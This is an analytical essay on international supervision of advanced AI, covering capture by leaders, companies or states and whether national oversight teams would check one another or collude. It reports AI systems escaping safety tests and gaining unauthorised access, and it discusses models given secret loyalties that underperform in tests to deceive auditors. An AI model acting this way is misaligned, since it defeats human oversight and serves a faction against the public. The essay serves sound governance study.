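# Whether international supervision of advanced AI could be trusted, and the problem of national loyalty in oversight teams

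## What international supervision would mean, and what it is meant to prevent

Proposals for international supervision of advanced AI would have people from outside a country watch how that country, or the companies in it, build and use the most capable AI systems. Supporters hope outsiders would catch dangerous accidents early, and that their presence would make it harder for a small group to use the technology for its own ends. The governments and scientists who called for such supervision in the autumn of 2026 wrote mostly about accidents. A seizure of control is the harder problem for oversight, because the overseers may report to the people attempting it.

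Suppose a country has gathered its AI work into one national project, and its president wants to use the newest model to stay in office past the next election. The model could read his opponents' messages, plan their removal from public posts, and do work that several thousand officials would otherwise have to agree to do. The project has safeguards on paper. Inspectors examine each model before use, but they work for a minister the president picks. The security service that guards the data centre and vets the staff reports to his office. An engineer who objects can go to court, but the government will ask for a closed hearing on national security grounds, and the president promoted the judges who will rule on that request. These safeguards can fail even if nobody involved is corrupt, because the president can take away the job, clearance or career of each person who is supposed to restrain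 him.

More inspectors of the same kind would not help, since the president could dismiss them too. Independent judges, a hostile legislature and a free press put a country in a better position, but they need information to act on, and a secret project gives them little. Foreign overseers are appealing because the president did not appoint them and cannot end their careers. He can expel them, but that would warn other governments that something was wrong.

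### Forms of capture

If the president succeeds, the result is capture, meaning that a project or its oversight comes to serve one leader, faction, company or state instead of those it should serve. The definition includes oversight because a leader who cannot win over the engineers may only need to win over the people who write the reports.

The case just described is capture by a leader, but a faction such as a ruling party or a group of officers could do the same. Such capture works through ordinary powers of appointment, secrecy and command, so each step may be lawful.

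Capture by a company differs because the state is the weaker party. A developer that builds the model under a government contract employs most of the people who understand it. Officials rely on the developer's engineers to explain the test results, and some officials hope to work there later. The company can then keep its best system for its own use, or in effect decide which rules apply to it, without anyone in government agreeing to this.

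In an international project, unlike a purely national one, one member state may gain control of what several states own on paper. The host state, where the data centres and staff are located, is the most likely to do so because it controls the local police and the power supply. A member that provides most of the chips or engineers would also have considerable leverage.

The oversight staff can themselves become the problem, because they have wide access and few people can check them. A small group of them could bury a finding, sell what they have seen, or threaten to halt a project as extortion. Giving overseers more authority to solve the other cases makes this danger worse.

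### What there is to supervise

The most visible part of an AI project is its equipment. Developers train frontier models, the most capable of their day, on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, in data centres that can draw as much power as a city. Overseers can learn how much computing power a country has by counting the chips, comparing serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records and reading the electricity meter. These checks show much less about how the computing power is used, because hospitals and advertisers use the same chips. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, according to *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, an analysis by the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

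A training run usually lasts weeks or months, during which those chips adjust a model until it does well on the material and goals its developers have chosen. Overseers who want to know what kind of model a run will produce have to ask what material and goals were used, and who could change them during the run. An insider could use this stage to plant a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person, group or state. Developers also continue training a model in shorter, cheaper rounds after the main run, so an inspector who found nothing wrong in March knows little about what the developers did in May.

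A training run produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever holds the file can run the model and alter it. The file would fit on a few portable drives, and because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, the owner may never notice. Some developers give the weights away deliberately, and then see far less of how people use or misuse the system, as the policy researchers Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*.

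Before release, evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving its users. They test the copy the developer gives them, and unless they can prove that the public, or the president's office, will get the same one, they have to take that on trust. Testing also carries risks. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries wrote in September 2026 that capable systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

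Deployment is the use of the finished model, including who may give it instructions, for what purposes, and with which restrictions switched off. The imaginary president can easily avoid any rule that applies only at release by running the model only inside his own offices. Mandatory testing before launch, the demand governments make most readily, would protect the public from a dangerous product but do little to stop him. Overseers who want to prevent capture also have to see internal use, which is much more to ask of a state.

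### Three arrangements

Proposals differ in how much of this they would open to foreigners. The most ambitious is a joint project, a single AI development effort that several governments own and oversee. It is commonly called a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together, though one plan is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that governments set up in 1964. In an inspection regime, states or companies keep their own AI projects, and outsiders check that they follow agreed rules. People call this an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A standards body would be the least intrusive. Its staff would write rules and tests and leave national authorities or the companies to apply them.

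Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, reportedly presented versions of the first two to his employees. This account comes from The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which summarises reporting by The Information based on unnamed sources. In the option modelled on the IAEA, an international body would audit models before release and verify safety practice at every frontier laboratory. In the "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the main laboratories would merge or pool their research in one international consortium, and participating countries would receive its models. The third option had no overseers. One developer would build an AI that can improve itself, gain overwhelming economic power and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which its rivals depend. This would be the most extreme form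 of capture by a company. Altman reportedly called it terrible and favoured global oversight. He also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, and that competitive pressure makes the arrangements he prefers hard to reach.

AI executives themselves proposed supervision of the lighter kind at the 2026 summit of the G7, a group of leading democratic economies. Under their common standards-setting framework, companies would share certain oversight duties with governments. *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, advised leaders to accept on the condition that government and civil society take part in the process and that the results are enforceable. Without government and civil society involved, the companies would be writing their own rules.

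Several proposals fall between these types. One comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would have developers show their own national authorities that a system will not cross agreed red lines. An international body would coordinate at first and could, over time, set standards for verification, the gathering of evidence that lets one party confirm another's compliance without taking its word. States could make access to their markets depend on meeting those standards.

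A standards body alone would barely constrain the imaginary president, because his own ministry would apply the standards. Under an inspection regime, outside inspectors would enter his data centre and might notice the misuse. They could report it, but he would still have the model in the meantime. In a joint project, he would need his co-owners to agree or not find out. If the data centre were on his territory, however, he could also send in the police.

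### Who would do the overseeing

Both an inspection regime and a joint project need an oversight team, meaning the people with access to an AI project whose job is to detect and report breaches of its rules. The team can consist of national representatives, whom their governments choose and who answer to those governments, or of international civil servants, who work for an international body and may not take instructions from any government. Many organisations also use seconded officials, who are government employees on loan to an international body. Because they expect to go back, they have a reason to keep their own ministry content.

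The central dilemma in choosing overseers is that a foreign overseer is independent of the host country's leader because she depends on another leader. Suppose a neighbouring state sends an inspector to the president's data centre. The president cannot pressure her because her salary, pension and next post all come from her own government, but that government can. It may want her to copy the weights, keep quiet about what she saw in return for a trade concession, or raise a false alarm to slow a rival down. Her presence helps only if she sees the breach, reports it to the common body, and that body is willing to act. Her government may have its own wishes at each of these steps.

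The exchange is still worth making if the sending government's interests differ from the president's on the one point that matters, his misuse of the model. They often would, because a neighbour has good reason to fear a leader who controls a powerful AI and answers to nobody at home. But a government that fears him may also be open to a bargain with him, and it could value a private share in the model's output more than a public scandal.

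International civil servants avoid this dependence in law. In practice, governments still vote on their organisation's budget and bargain over its senior posts, and every employee is a citizen of some country and usually has family in one. If a body freed its staff from all governments, it would have to decide who watches them, and it would risk capture by the overseers.

### Where matters stood in November 2026

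No international body appears to have the power to inspect a frontier AI project. The main appeals of the autumn were for governments to create one, or at least to consider it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, had already described many existing initiatives as voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles, and that has not changed much since. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) asked that the dialogue rest on a credible and independent scientific baseline.

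The most official of the appeals is the statement that the Dutch government published on 22 September on behalf of leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. According to Stanciuc's summary, they want mandatory testing before a model's launch, assessment by outside experts with sufficient access, common standards, and the sharing of reports on serious incidents. They were more careful about a new institution, saying that UN members should "consider" a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Verifying compliance would make it at least partly an inspection regime. The signatories include the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. The United States and China, whose projects most need watching, did not sign, nor did the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. Andy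 Burnham, the British prime minister, has said that he wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, followed with an open letter on 13 October. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a news agency's digest of a Reuters story, they want an international body to oversee standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. It would also keep a registry of significant security incidents, which would eventually become public. In the meantime, the scientists want developers to keep frontier models off external networks at first and accept independent oversight. The proposed body is closer to a standards body than an inspectorate. It is meant to address systems that break out, and would do little about leaders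 who misuse systems that work as intended. European officials do not all feel the same urgency. Days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, however, have urged the US government to back an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

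The US government has refused anything resembling outside control. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). President Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", but CNA also reported that he told Fox News that he and President Xi Jinping both want moderate safety rules and would work on them together. His government had already restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. China's position is less explicit. Xi said at Shenzhen that the two countries should keep AI under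 human control, which would not oblige either of them to admit inspectors.

The United States and China have agreed only to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first AI dialogue in September, under the mechanism the two countries use for trade disputes. After Xi's state visit later that month, both sides announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The wording in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) closely matches the American version, except that the White House prefers the term "super intelligence". Berkowitz observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was then unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected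 the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The governments then confirmed the next round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report.

Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in all military decisions that AI systems make. VOA, the American public broadcaster, noted that no written statement from the meeting contains this promise, so outsiders have nothing to check. The incident channel has a similar weakness, since each government would decide what to tell the other. Guo Shan, an economist interviewed by CNA, thought the prospects for safety talks had narrowed after a scandal over Nvidia chips that had allegedly reached China.

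Even a government that wanted to be candid might have little to share. Lee and Hedlin write that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that the accord leading companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadline and does not oblige them to notify regulators. The main federal testing agency has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China's government has wide authority over its technology companies but divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the country's most experienced evaluators work in private institutes that have no right to demand access to a company's best models. Lee and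 Hedlin expect binding and verifiable agreements between the United States and China to take a long time.

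## The case that rival national representatives would check one another

The case for staffing an oversight team with national representatives assumes that each of them will put her own country first, which is also the obvious objection to it. If a president took control of a powerful AI, neighbouring governments could lose their markets, their secrets and eventually their independence, so they have good reason to want him caught. An inspector from one of those countries can expect a promotion for exposing him, while one of his own inspectors would lose her job for doing the same.

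Political parties rely on mutual checking when they send observers to a vote count. Nobody expects these observers to be impartial. Each looks for tricks that would cost her own party votes, and the losers accept the count more readily because their own people watched it. A neutral official may be fairer, but she has less reason to search hard for a missing ballot box.

A government can also give its representative help that an international civil servant would lack. Its intelligence service may be able to confirm a suspicion, its engineers can study a puzzling test result, and its ministers can confront the president without first asking a committee. The president would also find it hard to buy off several such governments, because each one he approached would learn his plan, and a single government that thought its share too small could expose him by warning the rest.

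### What the representatives would have to catch

Until now, a leader who wanted to seize power has needed many people to go along with him. Ten soldiers were enough to carry out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, but running a country takes far more. Davidson said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), that Ghana could function well only if other parts of society cooperated, and that sufficiently powerful AI might replace them. The report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, well beyond the systems available when it was written in April 2025.

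One risk is AI that openly obeys an institution's leader. Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order or leak it, and a leader who replaces them with obedient AI removes that obstacle. He may not need to hide the change. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems across the executive branch will put his directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. He goes ahead even though officials resign and the media protest. In another, military officials buy robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first if the two conflict.

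Foreign overseers could reduce this risk while a developer is still training the model. They could read the model specification, which sets out how the model should behave, and object if it put one person's orders above the law. They would have much less influence once the model reached a ministry or an army, since few states would let a rival's officials inspect their chain of command. A war scare that led the government to buy military AI faster would also make it more likely to send the foreign overseers home.

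Secret loyalties are harder to deal with. In the report's longest scenario, the fictional head of a US government project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then orders them to make every later model secretly loyal to him, and each model passes the loyalty on to the next, including those the army eventually uses. The host government would want to discover this as much as any foreign government would, so the difficulty is in detecting it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar doubt that outside auditors would reliably notice, because they may have weaker AI than the project and may lack access to the training data or the model's internals. A foreign team would probably have both problems.

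Foreign overseers could help more by making tampering harder during development. The Forethought report recommends having several people review all the code that goes into a model. It also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and keeping copies in several safe places. A foreign capital is a good place for a copy because the president cannot order anyone there to replace it. The fingerprint would expose later tampering, but not a loyalty that an insider had planted before it was taken.

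Rival overseers could help most with exclusive access, where a few people have far more capable AI than everyone else. The president could reserve a new model for himself on security grounds, then have it plan his campaign against the legislature, search for legal loopholes or break into military systems. If four other governments can use the same model, they can ask it how such a campaign would work and how to defeat it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would give the public access to general strategic abilities where possible. Where that is too risky, they want trusted outsiders, including officials from trusted foreign governments, to have the same access as the head of state, or at least to monitor how he uses it. They are more cautious about hacking abilities, which they would give first to people defending critical systems, and about military abilities, which they want several government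 bodies to oversee. If a country puts all its AI development into one project, they recommend oversight by legislative committees, courts and "ideally by allied nations". They mention the Quebec Agreement, which set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee to manage the development of nuclear weapons, as a precedent for sharing decisions between countries.

Breaking up exclusive access would also weaken the other two risk factors. Someone with sole use of the best AI can have it hide a loyalty from weaker auditors, or advise on getting obedient systems into the army. A secretly loyal model can then preserve that person's advantage by doing poor work for everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suspect that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came their way. Wider access may therefore prevent some attempts altogether, since a president would first have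 to expel four foreign delegations.

### Why a coalition of democracies might resist dictatorship

Allied oversight is one safeguard among many in the coup report, but shared control is central to the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). He proposes that a coalition of democratic countries develop AGI together, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

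MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member will fear that another could disempower it, and so the members will probably demand checks and balances. He adds that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than one picked at random.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine leaders has a 10% chance of wanting autocracy, independently of the others. A project that answers to one of them then has a 10% chance of answering to a would-be autocrat. The median leader wants autocracy only if at least five of the nine do, and the chance of that is about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. In reality the nine would not be independent, since a war or an economic crisis could push many democracies in the same direction at once. The protection also depends on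 the median leader having the deciding vote. But MacAskill would give the United States a majority of the votes, so its president could settle ordinary questions alone and would need the others only for major ones.

A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI pulls so far ahead that it becomes, in effect, a world government. Outsiders might then be unable to restrain it, leaving the member governments as the main check. If one of them became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The note cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral project, 31% agreed. The gap supports MacAskill's preference for democracies, although 31% is still a large share, and the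 survey measured the views of citizens, not of their leaders.

MacAskill's two reasons, fear and a shared attachment to democracy, apply most strongly to different countries. Fear is strongest between adversaries, so China would watch an American project more suspiciously than Canada would. A shared attachment to democracy is strongest among allies, who are also the most likely to give one another the benefit of the doubt. MacAskill chose allies, partly because the Five Eyes already have arrangements for sharing secrets. He would invite China only later, because he presumes that the United States would refuse to have it as a founder. His coalition would be easier to form than one that included adversaries, but its members would have less of the suspicion that is supposed to make them vigilant.

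He compares the coalition with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Where the coalition would do better | Where it would do worse |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Limits the power of any one country; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits by formal agreement; possibly a larger lead, which would leave time to pause | More bureaucracy, which could mean falling behind or making dangerous mistakes; more participants, which makes secrets harder to protect |
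| Private companies under regulation | More likely to have a monopoly, which could reduce racing; more government involvement, which could improve security | More centralised, which could lead to abuse of power and less innovation |
| A global project led by the UN | Easier to bring about; would concede less to authoritarian states; deadlock in the Security Council would matter less | Weaker claim to legitimacy; China would probably stay outside, so a race or even a conflict could follow |

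The argument from rivalry is strongest when a joint international project is compared with a purely American one, which would have no foreign overseers. It is weaker when the alternative is several private companies. Companies of similar ability can already check one another to some extent, because each has AI good enough to examine what the others build. A joint project with a monopoly would end that. In the Forethought coup report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a single project would know far more than anyone else about how to hide and detect secret loyalties, and that nobody could rely on its audits of itself. Foreign overseers would therefore improve safety only if they more than made up for the loss of checks between companies. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralising development would probably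 do more harm than good because it concentrates power, though they are very uncertain.

MacAskill has similar doubts, and only tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option. He writes that it would be an unusual way to govern anything, and that it could suffer from bureaucracy and bad decisions or concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems that improve their own software will speed up progress only modestly, and that commercial incentives will lead companies to build AI that behaves as intended. Either would make a monopoly less necessary. He also concedes that the United States might not accept foreign-controlled kill switches, which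 are among his main safeguards against an American takeover of the project.

### How much each extra team adds

Suppose that when someone attempts to capture a project, a single oversight team stays silent with probability 0.3, either because it misses the signs or because its government tells it to keep quiet. The number is invented, but it shows why several teams are attractive. With one team, 30% of attempts go unreported. With five teams that succeed or fail independently, any one of which can raise the alarm, the chance that all five stay silent is

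0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243,

which is about 0.24%, or one attempt in 400.

Now suppose that the five act as two blocs. Three of the governments might depend on the same ally for their defence and follow its position, while the other two rely on a single intelligence assessment. The members of each bloc then either all report an attempt or all stay silent, so the chance of total silence is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Two independent teams would do equally well for less than half the salaries. Although five countries are still represented, an attempt is 37 times as likely to go unreported as it would be if all five acted independently.

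MacAskill's nine founding countries would have this problem. Five belong to one intelligence alliance, and the other four are military allies of the United States. If an American president attempted the capture, the other eight governments would all have the same reasons to hesitate.

Teams also need separate evidence. Five delegations that read the same logs, prepared by the host's engineers, will all miss whatever the engineers left out. If they examine new models with the help of AI from the project they are supervising, a secret loyalty in that AI could mislead all of them. If plotters can hide one attempt in ten so well that no team could detect it, adding more teams cannot bring the share of missed attempts below 10%. Giving the teams a second developer's AI, or a direct feed from the data centre, would help more than adding a sixth delegation.

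A system in which any team can raise the alarm will also produce false alarms. If each of five independent teams raises a false alarm in 5% of years, by mistake or to slow a competitor down, the project will have at least one in about 23% of years, and people may start to ignore alarms. Requiring two teams to agree would cut that to about 2%, but it would raise the chance that a real attempt goes unreported from 0.24% to about 3%. That tradeoff seems reasonable, and the rule would suit rivals well because two governments with opposed interests would rarely invent the same story.

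### What an alarm needs in order to work

The 0.3 in this calculation combines three ways a team can fail. It may not see the breach, may not understand what it has seen, or may answer to a government that does not want the breach exposed. To raise the alarm 70% of the time, a team must avoid each of these failures almost 90% of the time. If each failure has a 50% chance, a team raises the alarm only one time in eight, and even five independent teams together miss about half of all attempts.

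Much of the breach could happen where the team cannot see it. An inspector at the data centre may not know what instructions the president's office is sending to the model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in the Forethought report that a secretly loyal model could also underperform in tests on its owner's orders, so that outsiders underestimate its capabilities. If AI does most of the research, there will be fewer engineers who might tell an inspector that something is wrong.

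Even complete logs might not reveal misuse, because drafting speeches, searching for legal loopholes and deciding which laws to enforce are all ordinary political work, and the misuse might become apparent only over many sessions. A foreign inspector would struggle to judge whether a reorganisation of another country's courts is a reform or a power grab. Her government may also regard it as that country's internal affair, especially if every step is lawful. The comparison with a vote count fails here, because party observers can recognise a stuffed ballot box and both sides agree that it is cheating.

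Even if the team does understand, its government may choose to bargain with the president rather than expose him. A government that fears for its independence should not make such a bargain, because it will have little reason to trust the president's promises once he controls an AI that nobody can match.

Governments that all want the truth to come out can still stay silent, each waiting for another to speak. Whoever speaks first risks retaliation from the host, while everyone benefits from the warning. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that the expected harm from retaliation is 30% of what the warning is worth to each government. In the standard solution, each government speaks with a probability that leaves the others equally well off speaking or staying silent. For *n* governments, the chance that all stay silent is then 0.3 raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). That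 gives 9% for two governments and 22% for five, so adding governments makes silence more likely, because each has more reason to leave the job to another. The dilemma disappears if a government gains enough from making the accusation to outweigh the retaliation, for example by damaging a competitor. Real rivals would often gain in this way, which is a reason to prefer them to friends as overseers.

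The warning must also reach someone who can stop the president. MacAskill would let the leaders of every founding member shut down the data centres and would split the encrypted model weights among them, so a member that believed its representative could act at once. Without such powers, the other governments would have to apply pressure from outside. Countries in the chip supply chain could withhold processors or the machines that make them, which would hurt a project that needed to expand but would not switch off the chips it already had. Such pressure could also come too late. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect an advanced AI system could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. At that rate, the president's AI could do at least seven months' worth of thinking while a representative waited a week for instructions from her capital.

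## The case that national representatives would obstruct, spy or strike deals

Sceptics also expect national representatives to put their own countries first, and see this as a reason to keep them out of a frontier AI project. Most of the time nobody is trying to seize power, so a representative who wants to please her government has to do it in other ways, such as slowing down work that would help a competitor or copying what she sees. If someone does attempt a seizure, her government can agree to stay silent in exchange for concessions, and a government that depends on the host may stay silent without being offered any.

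### Obstruction

The simplest way for a national inspector to delay a project is to ask for another round of tests. Suppose a joint project has trained a model that designs computer chips, and the inspector's country has a chip industry to protect. She questions the size of the test sample, asks for the training logs and sends them to her capital for review. Her colleagues cannot prove bad faith, because a conscientious inspector might do the same, and she can do all this again with the next model.

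The harm from a delay depends on how far behind the project's competitors are. Losing a month would do little harm to a project two years ahead of everyone else, and the extra tests may even catch a problem, but it could lose the project its lead if a hostile state is only a month behind.

Governments that fear one another's influence over the team may also weaken it in advance. Urpelainen (2012), in *Unilateral Influence on International Bureaucrats*, models a contest in which states use rewards and punishments to steer the officials of an international body. He finds that states could limit the body's autonomy even if this leads to bad policies. An AI oversight team might need every member state's permission before each visit, which would warn a government with something to hide.

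### Espionage

To find a secret loyalty in a model, an inspector has to read the training code, look at the data and run experiments on the weights, which can also teach her how the developers built it. Guards can watch for the drive or network connection she would need to steal the weights, but she can memorize the methods. If she remembers which of ten training techniques worked, she could save her country's engineers months of failed experiments. Technical staff have passed secrets to their own countries before, as A. Q. Khan did when he took European centrifuge designs to Pakistan.

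AI companies have not had strong defences against insiders. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company then met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which it could "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Stopping the most capable states requires a higher level. Security may have improved since September 2024, but a foreign inspector is harder to guard against than an ordinary insider, because she has a legitimate reason to see the most sensitive material and may have an intelligence service's help.

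The host could protect itself by limiting her access, for example by letting her question the model but not inspect the weights or code. Those limits would also make a breach easier to hide. In the earlier illustration, each team had a 0.3 chance of staying silent about a capture. If restrictions doubled that to 0.6, five independent teams would miss about 8% of attempts instead of 0.24%.

### Collusion

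Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, explains why a supervisor and the person she supervises may both gain by hiding information. In his example, an engineer checks a sample of a worker's output for faulty pieces, and the employer sees only that the pieces have arrived. A fixed wage would leave the engineer no reason to lie if the employer could observe every payment between her and the worker. But if the worker can reward her secretly, the two can hide the faults and share the money the worker would have lost. In the simplest version of the model, her reports then become useless and the employer does better not to hire her. She becomes useful again if he can later observe something that depends on the true quality of the work and tie her pay to it.

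In AI oversight, the international body is the employer, the project is the worker and the inspector is the engineer. Tirole expects most hidden rewards to be something other than money, and governments have many to offer. The president could give a neighbour early access to the model, cheaper chips or support in a border dispute. If he refused to leave office, the international body would eventually learn the truth, but by then it might be unable to punish anyone.

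A government that saw the threat to its own independence should refuse, but sceptics answer that the president would present his plan as a domestic security programme rather than a seizure of power. He would ask his neighbour to overlook it, and the neighbour could agree without looking closely at its purpose.

Governments can also collude without making an offer. *Keeping tabs on your cooperating partners* (Kleine 2018) describes "national fiefdoms" in international organisations, where states tolerate one another's special influence over the areas that each values most. In a joint AI project, one government might ask no questions about the host army's use of the model while the host ignores that government's surveillance of its own citizens, with no secret agreement for anyone to discover.

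### Domination

A small country may depend on the host for its defence, its chips and its access to the model. Its representative can vote and speak like any other, but her government will hesitate to let her accuse the host. In MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the United States would hold 52% of the equity that determines voting power, and the other eight founding members would share 15%. Larger states can also afford more staff to watch the others, a difficulty Kleine notes in her account of how governments monitor one another.

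Some countries might therefore refuse to join. Urpelainen finds that states could refuse to delegate authority to an international body because they expect others to have too much influence over it. He also finds that states can limit this influence only if a disadvantaged state can credibly promise to compensate an advantaged one for accepting the limits. The Netherlands could offer a secure supply of the machines that make advanced chips, but New Zealand would have much less to offer.

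### Why an inspector would obey her government

In economists' terms, a national inspector is an agent with two principals, because she acts for both the international body and her own government. Her government usually has more to offer her. Suppose that her posting lasts three years and that she expects to work for her government for another twenty. If obeying her government would raise her later pay by a fifth, obedience is worth four years' salary to her. The international body can threaten to dismiss her, but that would cost her at most three years' salary, and less if her ministry takes her back. These numbers are invented, but a career at home will nearly always last longer than a posting abroad.

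A national representative's government can also see more of what she does than the international body can. It knows what it told her to do and can check her report for whether she did it. The body cannot tell whether she found nothing or kept quiet, so it has trouble punishing silence. It could pay her a bonus for each breach she reports, but that would encourage false accusations. If she defies her government, it may be able to prosecute her for revealing official secrets, and her family probably lives within its reach.

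Divided loyalty does not matter while both principals want the same thing. If her government wants the president exposed, an honest report will please everyone she works for. Her loyalties conflict when her government has made a deal with him, when the breach benefits her own country, or when harmless work would help a competitor.

The way governments choose their representatives makes the problem worse. Suppose that one in five qualified candidates would put the government's instructions above the common rules. When vetting candidates, the government recognises four-fifths of these loyalists and mistakes a tenth of the other candidates for loyalists. Of every 100 candidates, 24 would pass, and 16 of those would be loyalists. Vetting would therefore raise the chance that a candidate is a loyalist from 20% to 67%. Other governments can make the same inference, so they may doubt a representative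 even when she is honest. They would most readily believe her if her report hurt her own side.

Officials can face this suspicion even when the international body makes the final choice itself. In Columbia SIPA's *The International Civil Servant*, the Frenchman whom Kofi Annan appointed to run UN peacekeeping in 2000 recalls that he expected people to question his loyalty because he owed the job partly to his nationality. Once Annan had decided to appoint a Frenchman, the only other candidates were two other French government nominees.

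However, a biased official is sometimes the better choice. *A Servant of Two Masters* (2007) models an official who has private information about how policies will turn out. She can send public messages about it to two policymakers, who then bargain over what to do. A moderate official suits them best if both have to accept the result, but a biased one can be better if at least one policymaker can walk away and act alone. The paper uses UN weapons inspections in Iraq as its example. The host of an AI data centre can usually walk away too, by expelling the inspectors, so the most neutral candidate may not serve the other members best.

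Suspicion can also spread to governments that would otherwise have left their own nationals alone. In 1967, as Kleine recounts, the West German agriculture ministry complained that France, Italy and the Netherlands kept close ties with their citizens inside the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, and concluded that Germany should do the same. A similar contest broke out under Jacques Delors, who led the Commission from 1985 to 1995, when other commissioners came to suspect him of serving French interests. By 1989, the average commissioner had about 25 personal staff, compared with 14 in the 1970s. Commissioners got round the official limits partly by using staff paid by national governments. In an AI project, a similar contest would put more people near the model weights, many of them mainly to watch one another.

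### What each extra team costs

More teams make it less likely that everyone will stay silent about a capture, but they also bring more chances of obstruction and theft. Suppose that, in any year, each of five teams has a probability of 0.1 of obstructing work without good cause and a probability of 0.05 of leaking something important. If the teams act independently and any one of them can halt work, the chance of at least one groundless halt is

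1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41,

or 41%. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23,

or 23%. With a single team, the figures would be 10% and 5%. MacAskill would give the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches, and at the same rate of obstruction there would be a groundless halt in 61% of years.

The members could require several teams to agree before work stops. The table combines these obstruction rates with the earlier 0.3 chance that a team stays silent about a capture.

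| Teams that must agree to a halt | Chance of a groundless halt in a year | Chance that a captured project goes unstopped |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.24% |
| Two of five | 8% | 3% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 16% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 47% |

All the inputs are invented, and the only result is a trade-off. Requiring more votes to halt work makes it harder for an obstructive team to stop the project, but it also makes it harder to stop a president who has captured the project. He needs fewer accomplices as well, because he has to silence only three of the five teams under a three-vote rule, rather than all five when any one team can halt work.

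Voting rules don't prevent leaks, since one person is enough to cause one. Leaks also accumulate, because nobody can take back a stolen method or a copied file. If the chance of a leak is 23% a year, the chance of at least one within five years is 72%.

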